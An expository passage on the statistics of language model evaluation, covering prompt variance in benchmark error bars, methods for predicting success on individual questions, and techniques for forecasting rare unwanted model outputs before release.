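The usual error bar on a benchmark score covers only the choice of questions. If a researcher wants to estimate the average score over all reasonable prompts, using K random prompts and n random questions, the variance of the estimate is

V_prompt/K + V_question/n + V_match/(Kn)

V_prompt is the variance of the overall score across prompts, V_question is the variance of the success rate across questions, and V_match is the variance that arises because a prompt suits some questions better than others. Adding questions reduces the V_question and V_match terms but not the V_prompt term.

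Suppose the average score is 60% on 1,000 questions and scores under different prompts have a standard deviation of 5 points, so V_prompt is 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance of right and wrong answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If differences between questions account for half of it, as in many of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, V_question is 0.12, which leaves 0.1175 for V_match.

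| Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 1.2 points |

The usual formula, √(0.24/1,000), gives a standard error of 1.5 points, less than a third of the true 5.2 points with one prompt. Using 10,000 questions with that prompt would only reduce the true standard error to 5.0 points. If the researcher cares only about that one prompt, V_prompt does not apply and the usual formula is appropriate.

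For a scaling curve, it helps to use the same prompts at every model size. A prompt that lowers all the scores by 5 points then shifts the curve without changing its slope. If each size has its own random prompt, such shifts add noise around the curve. Using the same prompts doesn't remove the error that arises when a wording affects models differently, as with the two Flan-T5 models, where one wording helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. Only averaging over more prompts reduces this error.

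*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) applies a related idea to rankings, using results for 15 models with 100 prompts per subject. It can calculate separate intervals for variation across prompts and across questions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It repeatedly resamples both the tasks and the prompts to estimate the uncertainty in each model's rank. Each of the six models it compares could rank first or close to it if that model had its best prompt and its competitors had their worst.

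## Predicting success on a particular question

A developer may want to know how often a larger model, not yet trained, will answer a given question correctly. A user of an existing model may want to know which questions it will get right. A company about to release a model may want to know how often it will do something rare, such as answer a request it should have refused. All three forecasts are more specific than a benchmark score, but they use different data and have had different degrees of success.

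### From a smooth probability to a right or wrong answer

On a single multiple-choice question, the probability that a model gives to the correct answer often rises steadily with compute, but whether the model picks that answer is much less regular. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the regularity disappears. They tested five families of base models on twelve benchmarks and followed every question separately through three steps:

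1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability, measured against everything else it could have written.
2. The evaluation program divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options.
3. The program marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

The table follows one invented question with four options.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options | Log-probability of correct option | Share of correct option | Result |
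|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.007 | −4.61 | 40% | right |
| 10²¹ | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.010 | −3.91 | 25% | wrong |
| 10²² | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.010 | −3.22 | 50% | right |
| 10²³ | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.020 | −2.53 | 40% | wrong |

The probability of the correct option doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so its logarithm has a correlation of 1.00 with the logarithm of compute. The correct option's share of the total probability on the four options has a correlation of only 0.31, because the probability of the strongest wrong option rises and falls. The result, scored as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, has a correlation of −0.45. The smallest and largest models both give the correct option a 40% share, but only the smallest gets the question right. With four options, a share above 50% guarantees a right answer and a share below 25% guarantees a wrong one. In between,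 the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

The pattern was similar for real questions. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation between log-probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the second step, only 40% of questions had correlations that high, and the third step lowered the correlations further. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score hardly helped, because that score also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options.

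Part of the drop in the third step occurs because each result is either right or wrong, which limits how strongly it can correlate with log compute. Even in the most orderly case, where a question switches once from wrong to right as models grow, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.87, and it falls below 0.75 if the switch comes in the first or last quarter of the range. This limit does not explain the drop in the second step, because the share can take any value between 0 and 1.

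Accuracy over many questions can't be predicted from the average probabilities of correct and wrong options alone. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on every question, it scores 100% when it splits the other 60% evenly among three wrong options, but zero when it puts 50% on one of them. The average probability of a wrong option is 20% in both cases, so a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question.

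Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be possible, because the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They measured correlations across existing models and did not forecast the results of a larger one. Differences between random seeds would add further error to such a forecast.

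### Success rates that an ordinary test records as zero

When a model writes its answer, no listed wrong options get in the way, but small models often fail every time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, dealt with this by letting the model try far more often. Their method, PassUntil, draws random answers to a question until r of them are correct, and estimates the success rate as

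PU = r / K

where K is the number of answers drawn. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most 100,000 answers, or 10,000 on HumanEval. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts thus gets a score of 0.0002 instead of zero.

Stopping at the first success makes the estimate too high on average, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average of 1/K, where K is the number of samples drawn, is about 0.7%. Drawing until the second success lowers the average estimate to roughly twice the true rate.

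The table shows the success rates of six small models on two HumanEval problems.

| Parameters | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 billion | 5.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 billion | 35.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 36.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 billion | 56.8% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.7% | 0.81% |

With one answer per model, a test would almost certainly have recorded six failures on the harder problem. With many answers, the last three models show a trend. Hu and colleagues extend such trends with the formula

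PU = e^(−cN^(−α))

in which c and α differ from question to question. Taking the logarithm twice turns the curve into a straight line, so that log(−log PU) falls steadily with log N. A line through the three non-zero rates for the harder problem gives about 1.6% for a model with 2.4 billion parameters. The rates are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that the lowest one rests on a single correct answer out of 1,600. A second lucky answer would have changed the forecast to 1.3%.

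Hu and colleagues tested their forecasts on a model of that size, comparing one curve fitted to the average with separate curves for each question. They estimated the success rate from the loss on the reference answer where small models had too few successes to fit a curve. They used two series of models, one trained on code and one on a mix of code and other text.

| Test | Measured | One curve for the average | A curve for each question |
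|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the relative error of 0.05% in the first row, but it is the lowest of the four. The errors in the next two rows were 2.9% and 1.7%, and the error on Emoji Movie was 19%, which was worse than the single curve's. The target model also had only about 2.5 times the training compute of the largest model in the fit. Since the table compares averages, errors on individual questions may have canceled out. Hu and colleagues note that some questions did not follow the formula.

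Some whole tasks did not follow the formula either. On five of eight tasks that asked models to continue unusual patterns, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may have several internal ways of solving a problem. If each improves according to the formula and the best one determines the result, progress speeds up when a new one becomes the best. The speed-up would then be hard to predict from small models, because their successes come from the older method. This explanation fits the curves, but they describe their test of it as superficial.

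Chance successes can also distort measurements of very low success rates. In Emoji Movie, the model must name the film that a row of emojis describes, and a response counts as correct if it contains the title anywhere. A small model can therefore succeed by chance when the title is a common word such as "it", so Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 questions. They also did not apply PassUntil to multiple-choice tests, because guessing gives 25% accuracy, which hides any small improvement.

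The compute needed to sample answers also limits forecasts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* improved forecasts without extra sampling by taking a larger share of the answers from the hardest problems, where each answer is most informative.

### Ability and difficulty

Test designers in education have long predicted results on single questions with item response theory. In its simplest form, the probability that a test taker answers correctly is

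P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on every question, but the gain in percentage points depends on the difficulty.

| Difficulty b | Success rate at θ = 1 | Success rate at θ = 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
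| 1.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 3 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

If ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, each question follows an S-shaped curve, and a single number per model is enough to forecast success rates on every question of known difficulty. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) shows how several known scaling laws follow from this framework. It also uses a version with a third quantity, the discrimination d, which sets how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones:

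P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − b)))

The simpler version cannot describe a decaying instance, because in it greater ability raises the success rate on every question. In the second version, a decaying instance would need a negative d.

Researchers estimate b and d from other models' answers to a question, so the difficulty of a new question is unknown. Several teams have tried to predict difficulty from the question itself. *Messier* (2026) did this for 9,299 tasks given to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, predictions from task descriptions scored 0.508, barely above the baseline's 0.465. Predictions of relative difficulty within a benchmark scored 0.298, against −0.081 for the baseline. Descriptions therefore help predict which tasks in a benchmark are harder, but only a little.

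The text of a programming task can leave out what makes it hard. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) found that predictions improved when they used the state of the existing code, the tests and the reference solution as well as the problem statement. For a benchmark that no agent has tried, the method still gives only a coarse first estimate of difficulty.

Data for checking such forecasts are also limited. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) draws on results from 497 agent configurations on 5,230 tasks, but with an average of only 1.2 attempts for each pair of agent and task. This is enough to estimate how hard a task is for agents in general, but checking a forecast of one agent's success rate on one task would require far more attempts by that agent.

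### Why a forecast can be right on average and useless for one question

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a probability forecast. A forecast is calibrated if the model correctly answers about 70% of the questions given a probability of 70%, and likewise for other values. It discriminates if it gives higher probabilities to the questions the model gets right than to those the model gets wrong.

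Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, with 54 correct among the first 60 and 16 among the other 40. The table compares three ways of forecasting its results.

| Method | Forecast for first 60 | Forecast for other 40 | Average forecast | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 70% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
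| C | 50% | 20% | 38% | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the forecast and the actual success rate among questions with similar forecasts. AUROC, which measures discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

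Method A predicts the benchmark score exactly and is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell any question from any other. Method C separates the two groups as well as B does, but it would badly underestimate the score. The Brier score, here the mean squared error of these forecasts, reflects both virtues:

Brier score = squared calibration error − resolution + s(1 − s)

Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the overall rate s. For method B, the calibration error is 0, the resolution is 0.06 and s(1 − s) is 0.21, which gives 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses this kind of breakdown to judge how well models assess their own chances of success.

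*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy on a benchmark by averaging the predicted probability that each response is correct. Across model-benchmark pairs, the quality of the predictions for single responses explained only 0.5% of the variation in benchmark-level error in one setup and 9.7% in another. Some benchmark estimates were accurate even though the predictions barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Errors on single questions can cancel in the average, but that doesn't help a user who has to decide whether to trust one answer.

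### Predictors trained on past results

An assessor is a separate program that learns from a model's past successes and failures to estimate the model's chance of success on a new question. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built simple assessors for 41 models. They turned the text of each question into numbers in four ways and trained three kinds of classifier on each, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. The assessors did not use the model's answer or its internal activations.

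On new questions from MMLU-Pro, most assessors performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. Results were worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the assessors on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs of model and assessor performed best.

*PredictaBoard* also measures how many questions a user could safely give to the model. In the example above, a user who accepts a 10% error rate can use method B to hand over the first 60 questions and keep the rest. Method A doesn't distinguish between questions, so the user must either accept a 30% error rate or not use the model. On MMLU-Pro, the best pairs allowed a user to hand over many questions at a required accuracy of 80%, far fewer at 90%, and almost none above 95%. The best model scored 75% on the whole test.

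A better description of the questions improves the forecasts. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for what a question demands, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or higher, and a language model used them to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A 19th rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. One of the 18 scales, volume, measures how much work a question contains. Ten simple additions that all have to be right, for example, are harder than one, although none needs more mathematical skill.

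Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on these ratings for each of 15 models. They compared it with two others, one that used numerical summaries of the words and one that was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to predict success from the text. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
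| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word summaries | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted success no better than the fine-tuned model, though training on them took seconds instead of 300 hours. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the ratings held up much better, and the word summaries became worse than guessing. The demand-based assessor's calibration error rose from 0.01 on familiar tasks to 0.04 on new benchmarks. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) treats anything below 0.05 as well calibrated. Discrimination worsened more than calibration, most of all for reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

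These values are not directly comparable with the 0.7 from *PredictaBoard*, because it is easier to separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong in a mix of benchmarks than in a single one. Suppose a model scores 95% on one benchmark and 40% on another of equal size. An assessor that gives every question its benchmark's average score has an AUROC of 0.81, although it cannot distinguish between questions from the same benchmark. Such differences between tasks may explain part of the assessors' success on mixed tests.

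AUROC is also easy to mistake for accuracy. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the method, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and the AUROC on new tasks is 0.85. The two measures can differ widely. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so an assessor that always predicted success for o1 would have 84% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

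### Signals inside the model

Predictions can also use a model's internal activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations recorded after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort. The model answered each problem five times, and they scored its most common answer.

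| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

As the model became more accurate, the linear probe became worse at predicting which problems the model would solve. The nonlinear probe recovered most of the lost performance at high effort, so at least some of the information was still present in a form less accessible to a linear probe. A probe that reads the state before a long chain of reasoning also cannot detect errors the model makes later in that chain.

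Linear probes on the models' activations predicted how hard problems were for people more accurately than how hard they were for the models. On competition problems with difficulty scores from students' results, the probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rates from only five answers per problem, so noise explains part of the gap. A model's own difficulty still predicted its failures better than human difficulty did. A person who judges a question by how hard it looks can therefore misjudge whether a model will answer it correctly, especially if the model reasons at length.

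Even imperfect forecasts can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each MATH problem to one of several models and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. A wrong forecast here usually wastes some computation or leads to one wrong answer. The same error rate would be much less acceptable in a medical system.

Asking a model to predict its own success works less well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before they tried. All overestimated their success rate. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones and better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but most still did this less well, as measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models. The experiment left out extended reasoning,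 since a reasoning model could solve the task before giving its estimate.

### How often a rare outcome will occur

Developers usually test a model on far fewer prompts before release than the public will send afterward. If each prompt has a one in 100,000 chance of producing an unwanted response, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of producing none. A million prompts after release would produce about ten unwanted responses on average, so at least one is nearly certain even if there were none in the test.

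Prompts also differ in how risky they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of an unwanted response for each prompt in a test set, even if no such response had appeared. Most of these probabilities were tiny, and much of the risk came from the few largest. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among n prompts. For large n, Jones and colleagues found that it often follows

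−log Q(n) = k × n^(−s)

where k and s are constants. This has the same form as the direct law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, with the number of prompts in place of compute.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.0001 probability of failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.001 probability. The negative logarithm of the probability falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 75% of its former value. Assuming it falls to 75% again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the developer can forecast a probability of about 0.006 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 0.02 for the riskiest of 100,000, without having seen any failures.

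Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test set and checked it on sets up to a thousand times larger. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, had larger errors. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

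A margin of error of a factor of ten can be enough to tell whether a problem will appear once a year or every hour, though it would be useless for a benchmark score. The method depends heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the riskiest in the sample. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, which is false when people change their prompts in response to a model's refusals. The forecast covers more uses of a finished model, so it does not predict how a larger model would behave.

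Newer methods are designed to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples responses from an altered copy of the model that produces the unwanted behavior more often, then corrects for the alteration. If a response is 1,000 times as likely in the copy as in the original, it counts as one thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no examples of the behavior 95% of the time.

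*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of still rarer events by multiplying the probabilities of several more likely steps. If four steps each have a 1% probability given the one before, the probability that all four happen is one in 100 million. The paper also proposes new scoring rules, because the usual ones barely penalize errors at this scale. For example, a forecast of one in a thousand is a thousand times too high if the true probability is one in a million, but it raises the expected Brier score by only about 0.000001.

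Such estimates can be checked by direct sampling only when the event is common enough to count in a feasible number of responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found close agreement wherever it ran both methods. It makes no claim about accuracy for much smaller probabilities.
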